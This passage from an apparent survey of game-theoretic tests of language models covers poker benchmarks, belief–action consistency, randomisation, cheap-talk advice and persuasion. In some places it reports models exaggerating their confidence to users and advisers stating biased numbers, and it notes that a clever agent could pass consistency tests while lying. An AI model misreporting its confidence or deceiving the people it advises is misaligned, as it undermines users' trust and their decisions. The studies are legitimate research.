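A tester can isolate the step from belief to action by telling the agent what to expect from the other players. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, did this with eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Their games had complete information, so the players knew all the rules and payoffs and were unsure only about what the others would do.

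In the beauty contest game, everyone picks a number, usually between 0 and 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, usually two thirds. Someone who expects an average of 50 picks 33, and someone who expects others to reason that way picks 22. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0.

A model could recall those numbers from a textbook, so the researchers used numbers from 1,250 to 8,761 and a fraction of 0.9 to test how far models could follow a given belief. A player who expects an average in the middle of that range should pick about 4,505, and one who expects an average of 4,505 should pick about 4,054. Because models could still recognise the game, the researchers also invented the Unlabeled Matrix Game, a table of payoffs with six actions for each player and no story, name or published solution. A model has to work out the best reply from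 the payoffs.

Most of the models could find the best response to a given belief, even when the belief described an opponent who reasoned several levels deep. Reasoning models did better than the others, and many of the mistakes in the beauty contest were simple arithmetic errors. Memorised answers can't explain the result, since most models also succeeded in the invented game. The models may have memorised the method for finding a best response, but the test is meant to detect whether they know a method and can apply it to new numbers. The table is now public, so testers of later models should write a new one.

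When the researchers did not specify a belief, most models chose numbers consistent with about three or four levels of reasoning, although they could go further. They also adjusted to their opponents. In the standard beauty contest, o3 reasoned about two levels deep against humans but chose the equilibrium number against experts or other language models. Using fewer levels of reasoning can be the best response when opponents also stop early.

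The models did worse when they had to be unpredictable. In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. In equilibrium, players randomise among the numbers from 15 to 20. Models that worked out this equilibrium still tended to keep choosing the same one or two numbers, even at a higher temperature. One explanation from o3-mini was that every number in the range was equally good, so it would take 15. Choosing 15 once is a best response to an opponent who plays the equilibrium, but an opponent who expects 15 every time can ask for 14 and collect the bonus. A test of whether an agent's actions fit its stated beliefs would miss this weakness, so a tester also needs to measure how often the agent takes each action.

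Memorisation can raise an agent's equilibrium score but lower its consistency score. Suppose an agent has memorised that Omar should call with a queen a third of the time in Kuhn poker. When asked for its belief, it reasons from the deck alone and says 50 per cent. Its play is perfect, but its folds contradict its stated belief. Changing the bet size, as in the first card game, would expose the memorisation.

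### Why words and actions might disagree

When an agent's action does not fit its stated belief, the agent may have failed to act on what it believes, but most of the studies above cannot rule out all the other explanations.

The two prompts may have asked about different opponents. Kingston and colleagues told their models to assume an unexploitable opponent when stating a belief, but didn't describe the opponent when asking for an action. A model could sensibly expect an expert to bluff rarely and an ordinary player to bluff often. It might then state a low chance of a bluff but still call. The researchers consider this the main alternative explanation for their result and plan to repeat the test with matching prompts.

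Asking for the belief and the move in a single answer, as Joshi did, ensures that both concern the same situation, but it lets the agent adjust one to match the other. Separate questions can also make an agent seem more capable than it is. Joshi found that two models did 28 and 41 percentage points better when they judged isolated positions than during games.

The agent may also have acted on a belief it did not state. This is plausible because the probes found better information inside the models than their stated beliefs contained. Kingston and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the models' actions fitted the equilibrium posterior better than they fitted the stated belief. Overall, the actions fitted both about equally well, so there was no sign that a more accurate hidden belief guided the models' play. The check would have missed a hidden belief that was wrong in a different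 way from the stated one.

Finally, the agent's choices may reflect a goal other than maximising the payoff. Suppose Omar holds a queen, puts the chance of a jack at 40 per cent, and folds. Calling would lose an average of 0.4 coins and folding loses one, so folding is a mistake if he cares only about his average winnings. But if losing two coins felt four times as bad to him as losing one, a call would be worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.6 to him, compared with −1 for folding, and he would be right to fold. A model's choices might likewise reflect a tendency to avoid risk, or to avoid seeming aggressive, whatever the prompt tells it to maximise.

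Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a way to test an agent's stated beliefs without knowing its preferences. They gave models descriptions of patients, asked for the probability of a disease, and separately asked the models to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease. If that figure reflects all the model's information about the risk, the patients it diagnoses should be no more likely to have the disease than those for whom it rules the disease out. If they are more likely to have it, the model's decisions used information that its stated belief left out. This holds however the model weighs missed diagnoses against false alarms.

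Their other test is whether an agent's actions move in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. A cautious doctor and a bold one may start treatment at different probabilities, but neither should become less willing to treat as the disease becomes more likely. Yamin and colleagues proved that if an agent passes both tests, its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational decision-maker who really holds the stated beliefs. The agent itself might still hold different beliefs, and a clever enough agent could pass while lying.

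The study tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of diagnosis. In all 16 combinations, actions contained some information that the stated beliefs did not. Knowing the action as well as the stated belief reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of only 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, against 15 per cent for Llama. Actions clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine combinations, and clearly did not in only one.

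A tester could use the same method in a card game by looking at all the decisions where the agent holds a queen and says there is a 40 per cent chance that Ruth has the jack. If the agent calls more often when Ruth does have the jack, it is using information that its stated belief leaves out. The comparison has to hold the agent's own card fixed, because that card also affects what a call is worth.

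Asking an agent for its expected payoffs as well as probabilities can show where its reasoning departs from the theory. *The Confidence Game* (2026) describes a game in which an AI agent reports its confidence and a user decides whether to delegate a task to it. When the only equilibrium was for the agent always to exaggerate low confidence, a language model did so about 72 per cent of the time. The payoffs it said it expected showed that it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate and how safe its reputation would be later. Its choices made sense given those beliefs, so a tester who saw only the choices might have mistaken a forecasting error for a reluctance to exaggerate.

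### Results from stronger models

Most of these models are small or out of date. Kingston and colleagues tested models that had at most 14 billion parameters and were not trained to reason at length, and their next round will only go up to about 30 billion. Two of the studies used Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, and newer systems have replaced o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5. The gaps in these studies are therefore a poor guide to how large the gaps are in current models, particularly since the stronger models generally did better.

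Probes need access to a model's internal numbers, which companies do not provide for their leading models, but anyone can compare such a model's stated beliefs with its actions. Sobotka and colleagues did this with several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in March 2026. The gap between GPT-5.4 mini's stated beliefs and its actions largely disappeared in games with two actions, but returned when the researchers added a third. Two-action games such as Kuhn poker may be too easy to reveal the problem in newer models, so a tester who finds no gap in one should try a game with more choices before concluding that the model acts on what it believes.

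## Poker against near-optimal play

Programs can play full-size poker close to equilibrium, even though it offers many more choices than Kuhn poker. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each receive two private cards from an ordinary deck. Five shared cards follow face up, the first three together and the others one at a time. The players bet before the shared cards appear and again after each deal, and may bet any amount up to all their chips. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. One player starts with a forced bet called the small blind, and the other with a big blind twice that size. Researchers report results in big blinds won or lost per hundred hands (bb/100).

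The game fits Harsanyi's model almost exactly. A player's two cards are the type, the deck is the common prior and the shuffle is the lottery. Once a player has seen their own cards, the opponent could hold any of 1,225 pairs, all equally likely before the betting. The types are slightly correlated. A player without an ace assigns a probability of 6/1,225 to the opponent holding a pair of aces, and a player with one ace assigns 3/1,225. Each bet then changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Poker players call the resulting posterior distribution the opponent's *range*. A good player also keeps track of their own range as the opponent sees it, which is a second-order belief.

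### How programs came to play it well

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that the game tree has more than 10¹⁶⁴ points, so no computer can store a regret total for each decision. Programs such as Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, solve a smaller game that treats similar hands as one and allows only a few bet sizes. DeepStack and Libratus beat professional players in matches in late 2016 and early 2017 by also recalculating the rest of their strategy during each hand. Libratus used more than 15 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). In 2019, according to the magazine Card Player, Pluribus beat five elite professionals at the same table, although equilibrium play carries no guarantee with more than two players.

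Companies now sell such programs to people who want to study poker. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes how one company opened its program, GTO Wizard AI, to researchers as a standard opponent. ("GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal", poker players' term for equilibrium play.) The program learned by playing against itself and computes its strategy during the hand. It beat Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands, whereas a strong professional typically wins about 5 bb/100.

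### Taking the luck out of a match

A bad player can be lucky enough to win at poker over thousands of hands. The benchmark removes most of the effect of luck with a method called AIVAT, which relies on knowing the exact probabilities of the cards dealt and of the reference program's actions. The first card game illustrates the method if Ruth is the reference program and Omar is the agent.

1. Suppose Ruth bets and Omar calls. He wins or loses two coins depending on her card, but in equilibrium she has the high card three times in four when she bets. The tester ignores the card she turns over and records the average, ¾ × (−2) + ¼ × 2 = −1.
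2. Ruth gives up in a third of all hands, which is worth +1 to Omar, and bets in the rest, which is worth −1 to him. His average is therefore −1/3. When she gives up, he is 4/3 better off than average through no merit of his own, so the tester subtracts 4/3. When she bets, the tester adds 2/3.

Every hand now scores exactly −1/3, the game's value to Omar. The second correction favours neither player because it averages zero (⅓ × 4/3 = ⅔ × 2/3). It still averages zero if the tester misjudges what a situation is worth, because the tester measures luck against the average of the same estimates, though poor estimates leave more luck in the score.

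In the last section, Ruth bluffed with a quarter of her low cards, and Omar would have had to call about 256 bets before his losses clearly showed that calling was a mistake. A tester who knows Ruth's strategy can score each decision by its expected value, which is −1.2 for a call and −1 for a fold, so the mistake is visible in a single hand. In full-size poker the tester can only estimate these values, but AIVAT still cuts the standard deviation of the results to about a third, so a match needs roughly a tenth as many hands.

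### Language models against the program

Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands, starting every hand with 200 big blinds. They described the hand in a text prompt and told the model that its opponent was trying to approximate an equilibrium. The model responded with an action and a sentence or two of reasoning. It had no calculator or other tools.

| Agent | Luck-adjusted result (bb/100) | Standard error |
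|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| Folds at every opportunity | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Acts at random | −284.9 | 15.1 |

Without the adjustment, GPT-5.4 with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6 would have appeared better than the program, since they won 29 and 21 bb/100 in actual chips. The top three models are too close to rank. Reasoning cut GPT-5.4's adjusted loss by more than two thirds. Grok 4 did no better, within the margin of error, than an agent that folds whenever it can.

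Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2 per cent of hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit, and the error persisted for the rest of the hand. Older models made stranger mistakes. GPT-4 once misread three fives among the shared cards as five of a kind.

When the small blind raised, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with nearly everything else. An observant opponent would know that a second raise meant a premium hand, just as Omar would learn to fold if Ruth never bluffed. Provost and colleagues conclude that the models choose the best action for the cards in front of them and seldom consider each side's range, the set of hands it could hold. The charts of the models' opening play support the first claim, but the second is inferred from play and very short explanations, because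 nobody asked the models what cards they thought the opponent held. Stated beliefs and actions often diverge, so a model could estimate a reasonable range and still ignore it when choosing an action.

The benchmark also misses a class of mistakes. Provost and colleagues distinguish *expected-value mistakes*, which lose chips even to an equilibrium player, from *frequency mistakes*, in which a player takes an acceptable action too often or too rarely. In the card game above, for example, Omar would score −1/3 however often he called. Their program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so only expected-value mistakes lose chips to it. A model that loses 16 bb/100 to the program could lose far more to an opponent who studied the model's habits.

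### What a solver repairs

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) searched models' written reasoning for the causes of bad play. They tested eight models, from Qwen2.5-3B to o4-mini, in Leduc poker and in a version of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The models relied on rules of thumb instead of working out ranges and odds. They also got facts wrong. For example, GPT-4o proposed folding a king and a ten as a weak hand, although the hand's average share of the pot would have been about 60 per cent. The models sometimes acted against their own conclusions too. Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three, then raised.

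To see how common these flaws were, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 reasoning samples from each of five models on a scale from 0 to 2. In Leduc, o4-mini scored 1.80 for avoiding rules of thumb, 1.56 for factual accuracy and 1.85 for acting on its reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.53, 0.18 and 1.53. By this measure, the knowing-doing gap was the smallest of the three problems, at least for the weaker models. But the models wrote their reasoning and action together, which is an easier test than Kingston and colleagues' separate questions.

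Training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's reliance on rules of thumb more than it improved its factual accuracy. The model was first trained on about 5,000 solver decisions with explanations, then with rewards based on a solver's regrets. In Leduc, its score for avoiding rules of thumb rose from 0.95 to 1.93, while its factual accuracy score rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. It still lost 34 chips to CFR+ over 100 games, compared with 68.5 before training.

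The team then let the same model consult a solver, in a system called ToolPoker. A single request returned the solver's recommended action, probabilities for the opponent's hand and the chances of winning. The loss to CFR+ in Leduc fell to 3 chips, and the loss to a neural-network version of CFR in fixed-bet hold'em fell from 101 to 5. Scores for all three qualities of reasoning came close to the maximum. Each pair of opponents replayed the same deals with their seats swapped, which cancels some of the luck. A hundred games are still too few to establish exact differences, but the improvement is too large and consistent to dismiss.

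ToolPoker gave the model both the answer and the calculations it had been getting wrong, so near-equilibrium play mainly shows that the model learned to request the answer and repeat it. That may be what a user wants, but someone testing reasoning about hidden information has to decide beforehand whether the agent may use a solver, and score a model with a solver as a different agent from the model alone.

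### Rules in place of a solver

*PokerSkill* achieved strong play without running a solver during games. An ordinary program classifies the player's hand and the shared cards and summarises the betting. It then selects relevant advice from a library written by experienced players, which covers about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand. The program also rules out some actions using a limit on how many large bets each hand can reasonably make or call. The language model chooses from the remaining actions.

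Li and colleagues played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI with each agent. Their results, converted to bb/100, were:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| No model, always the first permitted action | – | −13.2 |

GPT-5.5 alone and the rules alone lost equally heavily, and the combination lost less than half as much, so the model contributed something that the rules lacked. The size of that contribution is less clear, because always taking the first permitted action is a crude way to use the rules, and a better fixed method of choosing might have narrowed the gap. All three combinations lost less than the 19.4 bb/100 that Slumbot had lost to the same program.

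Li and colleagues think models know the right poker principles but often apply the wrong one to the decision at hand. The result fits this, but the program also read the cards for the model, which could account for some of the gain. In an example they quote, Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four when the shared cards were 5, 4, 3, 4 and 3, and wrote that it had nothing. It had a full house, though they describe the hand as three fours. The method is "solver-free" only in the sense that nothing calls a solver during play. The experts learned from solver analysis, and the library includes tables of equilibrium frequencies for the opening bets.

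A solver's raw output is not much use as advice. It might prescribe calling with one hand 70 per cent of the time and folding a very similar one, without explaining why. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the explanation in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*. They trained a decision tree on more than 250 million solver decisions, allowing it only five quantities at each branch so that a person could follow it. To explain how the solver plays a hand, their method finds another hand that the player could have held in the same situation and that the solver plays differently, then describes in words how the two hands differ.

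In one case the shared cards are 8, 6 and 5, and a player with a ten and a nine faces a raise. GPT-5.5 mostly favoured folding, since only a seven would complete a straight. The solver never folds this hand but mixes calls and raises, partly because a player who always folded it could never hold the best straight when a seven came. After a comparison with a jack and a four, a hand that should be folded, GPT-5.5 moved towards the solver's mixture.

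Wang and colleagues tested eight configurations of Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models on hands whose solver strategy the models had not seen. They measured the average gap per action between the model's probabilities and the solver's:

| What the model received | Average gap |
|---|---|
| The situation and the hand | 0.211 |
| The solver's numerical summaries as well | 0.256 |
| The hand's path through the tree | 0.173 |
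| The rule from a contrasting hand | 0.100 |

The raw numbers made the predictions worse, so the models' difficulty was not simply a lack of information. With the contrasting rule, the models also picked the solver's most likely action 76 per cent of the time, up from 57. However, the method uses the solver's strategy for the hidden hand to choose the comparison, and shows only hands that the solver plays differently, so the choice reveals a little of the answer. The models also predicted strategies only at single decisions and did not play whole games.

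### Randomising at set frequencies

These frequencies follow from the size of the pot and the bet. Suppose there are P coins in the pot on the last round, and Ruth bets B. Her strong hands always win if Omar calls, and her bluffs always lose. If a share x of her bets are bluffs, calling wins him P + B with probability x and loses B otherwise, so he is indifferent between calling and folding when

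x(P + B) = (1 − x)B, which gives x = B / (P + 2B).

Ruth's bluffs break even when Omar calls with probability P / (P + B), where P is the pot before the bet and B is the bet. With two coins in the pot and a bet of one, a quarter of Ruth's bets should be bluffs and Omar should call two-thirds of the time, as in the first card game. With a bet the size of the pot, a third of her bets should be bluffs and he should call half the time. If Ruth bluffs more than this, Omar can profit by always calling, and if she bluffs less, he can profit by always folding.

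A player's equilibrium frequencies thus depend on the *opponent's* incentives. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested whether models' play fits this pattern in a version of matching pennies with an adjustable prize, k. Ruth's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Omar plays Left | Omar plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Ruth plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Ruth plays Top with probability p, Omar expects p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right. These are equal only when p is ½, so she should play Top half the time, however large her prize is. Omar must adjust instead, by playing Left with probability 1/k.

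Foster tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models on the game. Playing as Ruth, with k at 8 and reasoning on, each model chose Top at least 95 per cent of the time. If Ruth always plays Top, Omar can always play Right, which leaves her with 1 instead of the 1.875 she would average in equilibrium. In a sample of replies, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku (when playing as Omar) worked out the equilibrium mixture every time but then argued for a single action. After working out the mixture, one Gemma 4 reply continued, "But since I have to pick one."

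That is defensible once, like o3-mini's choice of 15 in the 11–20 game, but thousands of copies of the model will pick the same action, and an opponent can learn which one. An overall average can also hide the problem. With k at 2, Gemma 4 chose Top exactly half the time in Ruth's seat only because it always chose the action listed first, and Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts.

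Foster then removed the game and told the models what probabilities to use. Given unequal odds, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier action every time, and Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies. When shown their earlier choices and asked for even odds, most models instead alternated between the two actions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences of ten contained exactly five of each action, a split that ten fair coin tosses would produce only about a quarter of the time.

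A random-number tool cut the average error on this part of the problem from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the matching game, a model also has to decide to use the tool. Haiku and Luna usually did, and an opponent could no longer make a clear profit from their habits. Gemini drew a number for every decision when k was 2, but for only 38 per cent of decisions when k was 8. An informed opponent could still gain between 4 and 14 per cent against Gemini and the three open models.

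In full-size poker, a player can use the cards for much of the randomising. If Ruth's low card were equally likely to be a two, a three or a four, she could bluff with every two and never with the others, and Omar would face the same one-in-three bluffing rate. This works only for a player who plans for all the hands they might hold. GPT-5.3's habit of raising again only with its best hands is a failure of that planning, and a random-number tool alone would not fix it.

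### What a poker score measures

A loss of 16 bb/100 combines the effects of misread cards, bad arithmetic, poor randomising that leads to losing moves, and wrong inferences about the opponent's hand. PokerSkill dealt with several of these at once, so we can't infer from its success which mattered most. A tester could separate them by fixing one at a time. The prompt could first describe the model's hand in plain words, then include the odds of winning against each possible hand, and finally give the opponent's range. If only the range raised the score, the model's main weakness would be inference about hidden cards.

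Inferring an opponent's habits needs a different kind of test, because an equilibrium player offers almost nothing to exploit. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) uses beatable opponents and compares agents with and without memory of earlier play. Memory raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's total winnings by about 33 points but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by 102. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained about 59 points in one set-up and lost 202 in another that gave it a notepad. How well an agent uses what it has seen evidently depends on how the tester stores that information.

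The ranking of models can depend on how their results are summarized. *Poker Arena* (2026) scored seven models on nine skills as well as on chips won. Claude won the most chips but ranked fifth on average skill score, while Grok ranked first on average skill score and second on chips.

Matches between models measure their strength relative to each other. Claude Opus 4.5 won 17.6 bb/100 against other language models in *Game Arena* (2026) but lost 22.3 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI. The ratings for the newest models are also relative. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (November 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra an Elo rating of 439 at heads-up no-limit hold'em, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 412, Claude Fable 5.1 at 379 and Claude Opus 5 at 375. (Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings. On the usual scale, a lead of 60 points means winning about 59 per cent of the time.) The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra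 and GPT-5.5 overlap. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI, which gives a rough idea of how models with similar ratings would do against it, but a higher rating need not mean play closer to equilibrium. If every model bluffs too rarely, the one that folds most readily to a bet will be rated higher, although an equilibrium opponent would beat it by bluffing more often.

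## Tests with messages, auctions and bargaining

A poker player who wants to mislead an opponent has to risk chips. In many other situations, the player with private information can just talk, as when an adviser tells a client what a report contains or a seller describes a used bicycle. These games also have equilibria, but they are harder to use as standards because the players' interests partly agree. An agent may depart from equilibrium by being more honest or generous than it needs to be, and both players may gain.

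### Advice that costs nothing

Game theorists call messages *cheap talk* if they are free to send, impossible to check and not binding. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. Suppose Ruth advises Omar on what share of his savings to invest. She knows the share that would be best for him, ω, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She sends him a message, and he chooses a share. He wants to invest ω, but she earns a commission and wants him to invest ω + b, where b is her bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen share and their own ideal.

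Let b be 0.12. If Omar believed any number Ruth gave him, she would say ω + 0.12. If he learned to subtract 0.12, she would add 0.24, so exact numbers can't be trusted in equilibrium. But Ruth can credibly say "low" or "high". Suppose "low" means that ω is below some cut t. Omar's best choice is then the middle of the interval, which is t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high". When ω is exactly t, Ruth must be indifferent between the two messages, so her ideal of t + 0.12 must lie halfway between his two choices:

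t + 0.12 = ½ × (t/2 + (1 + t)/2) = (1 + 2t)/4.

This gives t = 0.26, so Omar invests 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high". At the cut, Ruth wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both amounts. If ω is 0.20, she wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, so she says "low". If ω is 0.30, she wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so she says "high".

With more than two intervals, the same condition makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. Three intervals are impossible when b is 0.12, because the second and third would have to be 0.48 and 0.96 longer than the first, and those differences alone total 1.44, which is more than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the message carries no information. A "babbling" equilibrium also always exists, in which Ruth's messages carry no information and Omar invests half regardless of what she says.

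These are the average losses when b is 0.12:

| | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Omar learns ω exactly | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Two intervals | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| Babbling | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |

Both players would be better off if Omar learned ω exactly, but that can't happen in equilibrium because Ruth would exaggerate if he believed her.

### How models give biased advice

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight language models in Ruth's position, with biases from 0 to 0.12, and compared them with the equilibrium that has the most intervals. A model that reveals less than this equilibrium does may be playing one of the others, but a model that reveals more is not playing any equilibrium.

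The models revealed far more than they would in equilibrium, usually by stating ω plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5 per cent of their numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale from 0 (the messages reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal ω almost exactly), the models averaged 0.82 with a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 in equilibrium. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which too often failed to follow the required format. Telling a model to be honest or to maximise its own payoff made almost no difference.

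Whether revealing too much was a mistake depends on the listener. The study's "Omar" was a statistical program fitted to each model's own messages, so it subtracted their exaggeration. Against that listener, a model with a bias of 0.12 that always adds 0.12 loses 0.0144, while it would lose 0.0496 by sending the equilibrium messages. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that revealing too much was the better choice here, so it can't count as an error.

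The information score doesn't quite measure honesty either. An adviser that says 0.42 when the right share is 0.30 has said something false, but the score doesn't detect this because a constant exaggeration is easy to undo. A client who believed the number would do exactly what the adviser wanted, but would lose at most 0.0144 on average, less than half his loss in equilibrium. To score honesty, a tester has to compare the stated number with the true one.

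The models' reasoning ability showed only when they were given the number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 per cent. Four models without extended reasoning never named a correct one. The formula for the intervals is in textbooks, so the successful models may have remembered it. In a further check, the researchers gave the models a number too large for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of messages, which suggests that it sometimes checked the number. The other models almost never named such an interval.

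The team nearly missed these results because the scoring program originally misread messages that named intervals. It read "Interval 7" as the number 7, and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. At the smallest bias, GPT-5.5 had named exact equilibrium intervals in 80 per cent of its messages, but the program counted only two intervals instead of seven. The team corrected the program and also began checking the text of each message directly, without a fitted model.

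A test with a fixed listener would separate honesty from error more clearly. Suppose the prompt says that "low" means below 0.5, and Omar believes what he hears, investing 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". With a bias of 0.12, Ruth earns more by saying "high" whenever ω is above 0.38. Between 0.38 and 0.5, she therefore earns more by lying than by honestly saying "low". If she says "high" when ω is below 0.38, she has both lied and made a mistake.

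### Messages about intentions

Cheap talk can also concern what a player is about to do. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play four two-action games for ten rounds each. In half the games, each player could send one sentence before every round. Both players knew all the payoffs, so neither had hidden facts to be honest about.

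The models changed their action between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Most of the drop came from Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, and the effect was much smaller for the other two models, Gemma 2 and Falcon 3. In five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, messages made play less steady.

Lorè and colleagues measured how steadily the models kept to one action, not how close their play was to an equilibrium. Changing one's action can be a sensible reply to the other player. But in Harmony, one of the four games, switching after every round is an error by any standard, because one action is better whatever the other player does, and both players get their highest possible payoff if both choose it. Without messages, both copies of Qwen still switched after every round in 591 of 600 Harmony games. Messages also raised average payoffs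 in all four games, so they did more than make the models repeat themselves. A tester could use the same set-up to study honesty about intentions by comparing the action an agent announces with the one it takes.

### Persuasion with a rule fixed in advance

Ruth can do better than she would with cheap talk if she can commit to a rule for what she will reveal. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out the best such rule in 2011, in a theory called *Bayesian persuasion*.

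Suppose Ruth sells used bicycles, of which a quarter are sound. Omar buys one only if he thinks the chance that it is sound is at least one half, so without further information he never buys. Before seeing a bicycle, Ruth chooses an inspection whose accuracy Omar knows. It passes every sound bicycle and a third of the faulty ones, so half of all bicycles pass, since ¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½. After a pass,

P(sound | pass) = ¼ / ½ = ½,

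and Omar buys. Ruth sells half her bicycles, while a perfectly accurate inspection would sell only a quarter.

Ruth can't sell more than half the bicycles. Under Bayes' rule, Omar's posteriors must average to his prior of ¼, and here they are ½ and 0, equally often. If he bought more than half the time, with a belief of at least ½ each time, the average would be above ¼. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method is to plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and draw the lowest curve that stays on or above the plot and never bends upwards. Ruth's payoff is 0 for beliefs below ½ and 1 from there on, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of ½, then stays flat. At the prior of ¼, its height is ½, which is the largest share of bicycles she can sell.

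The inspection works only if Ruth commits to its result in advance. If she could change the result after seeing the bicycle, she would pass every bicycle, and Omar would learn nothing from a pass. Omar isn't deceived, because he knows how often faulty bicycles pass, but he doesn't gain from the inspection either, because after a pass he is only just willing to buy.

An agent in Ruth's role can miss the optimum in two ways. It can miscalculate and design an inspection that passes half the faulty bicycles, in which case Omar's belief after a pass is only 0.4 and he buys nothing. It can also design an inspection that passes no faulty bicycles, giving up half its possible sales but telling Omar the truth, which may be a deliberate choice.

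*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds a benchmark on this theory. A model argues for a claim from a debate website or a similar source, and a second model, usually Llama-3.1-8B, gives its position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The score is the average number of points by which that position moves.

| Model | One message | Three rounds |
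|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, raised the three-round score of a much smaller Llama model from 0.21 to 0.38.

The benchmark uses the theory's vocabulary more than its standard. The models write arguments without committing to a rule, and nobody knows the probability that a controversial claim is true, so there is no optimum to compare the arguments with. A low score could mean that a model argued poorly or that it presented both sides fairly.

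Bayes' rule limits such scores. If a Bayesian's starting belief is right on average, evidence can't move it in a predictable direction. Rounding to the nearest of seven points can lower a listener's rating by half a point before the argument and raise it by half a point afterwards, so the average gain can't exceed one point. DeepSeek-R1 gained more than that with Llama over three rounds, and it gained 1.48 points from a single message with another listener, Mistral-7B. Either the listeners started out too sceptical or they gave the arguments too much weight. Cheng and You had 45 people review transcripts and concluded that Llama's ratings changed in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But people can also be persuaded too easily, and the large difference between Llama and Mistral shows that the score depends heavily on the listener.

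### The winner's curse

In the first-price auction from an earlier section, each bidder knew what the painting was worth to them. In a *common-value auction*, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. Winning is bad news about the item's value, because it suggests that the other bidders had lower estimates.

Suppose Ruth and Omar bid for drilling rights whose value is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide range. Each has a private survey estimate of that value, which is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, independently of the other's. If Ruth's estimate is 50, the rights are equally likely to be worth 40 or 60, which averages 50.

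Now suppose the higher survey wins the auction, with a coin toss if the two are the same. If the rights are worth 40, Omar's survey says 50 or 30, so Ruth wins three times in four. If they are worth 60, his survey says 70 or 50, so she wins one time in four. When she wins, the rights are therefore worth an average of

¾ × 40 + ¼ × 60 = 45.

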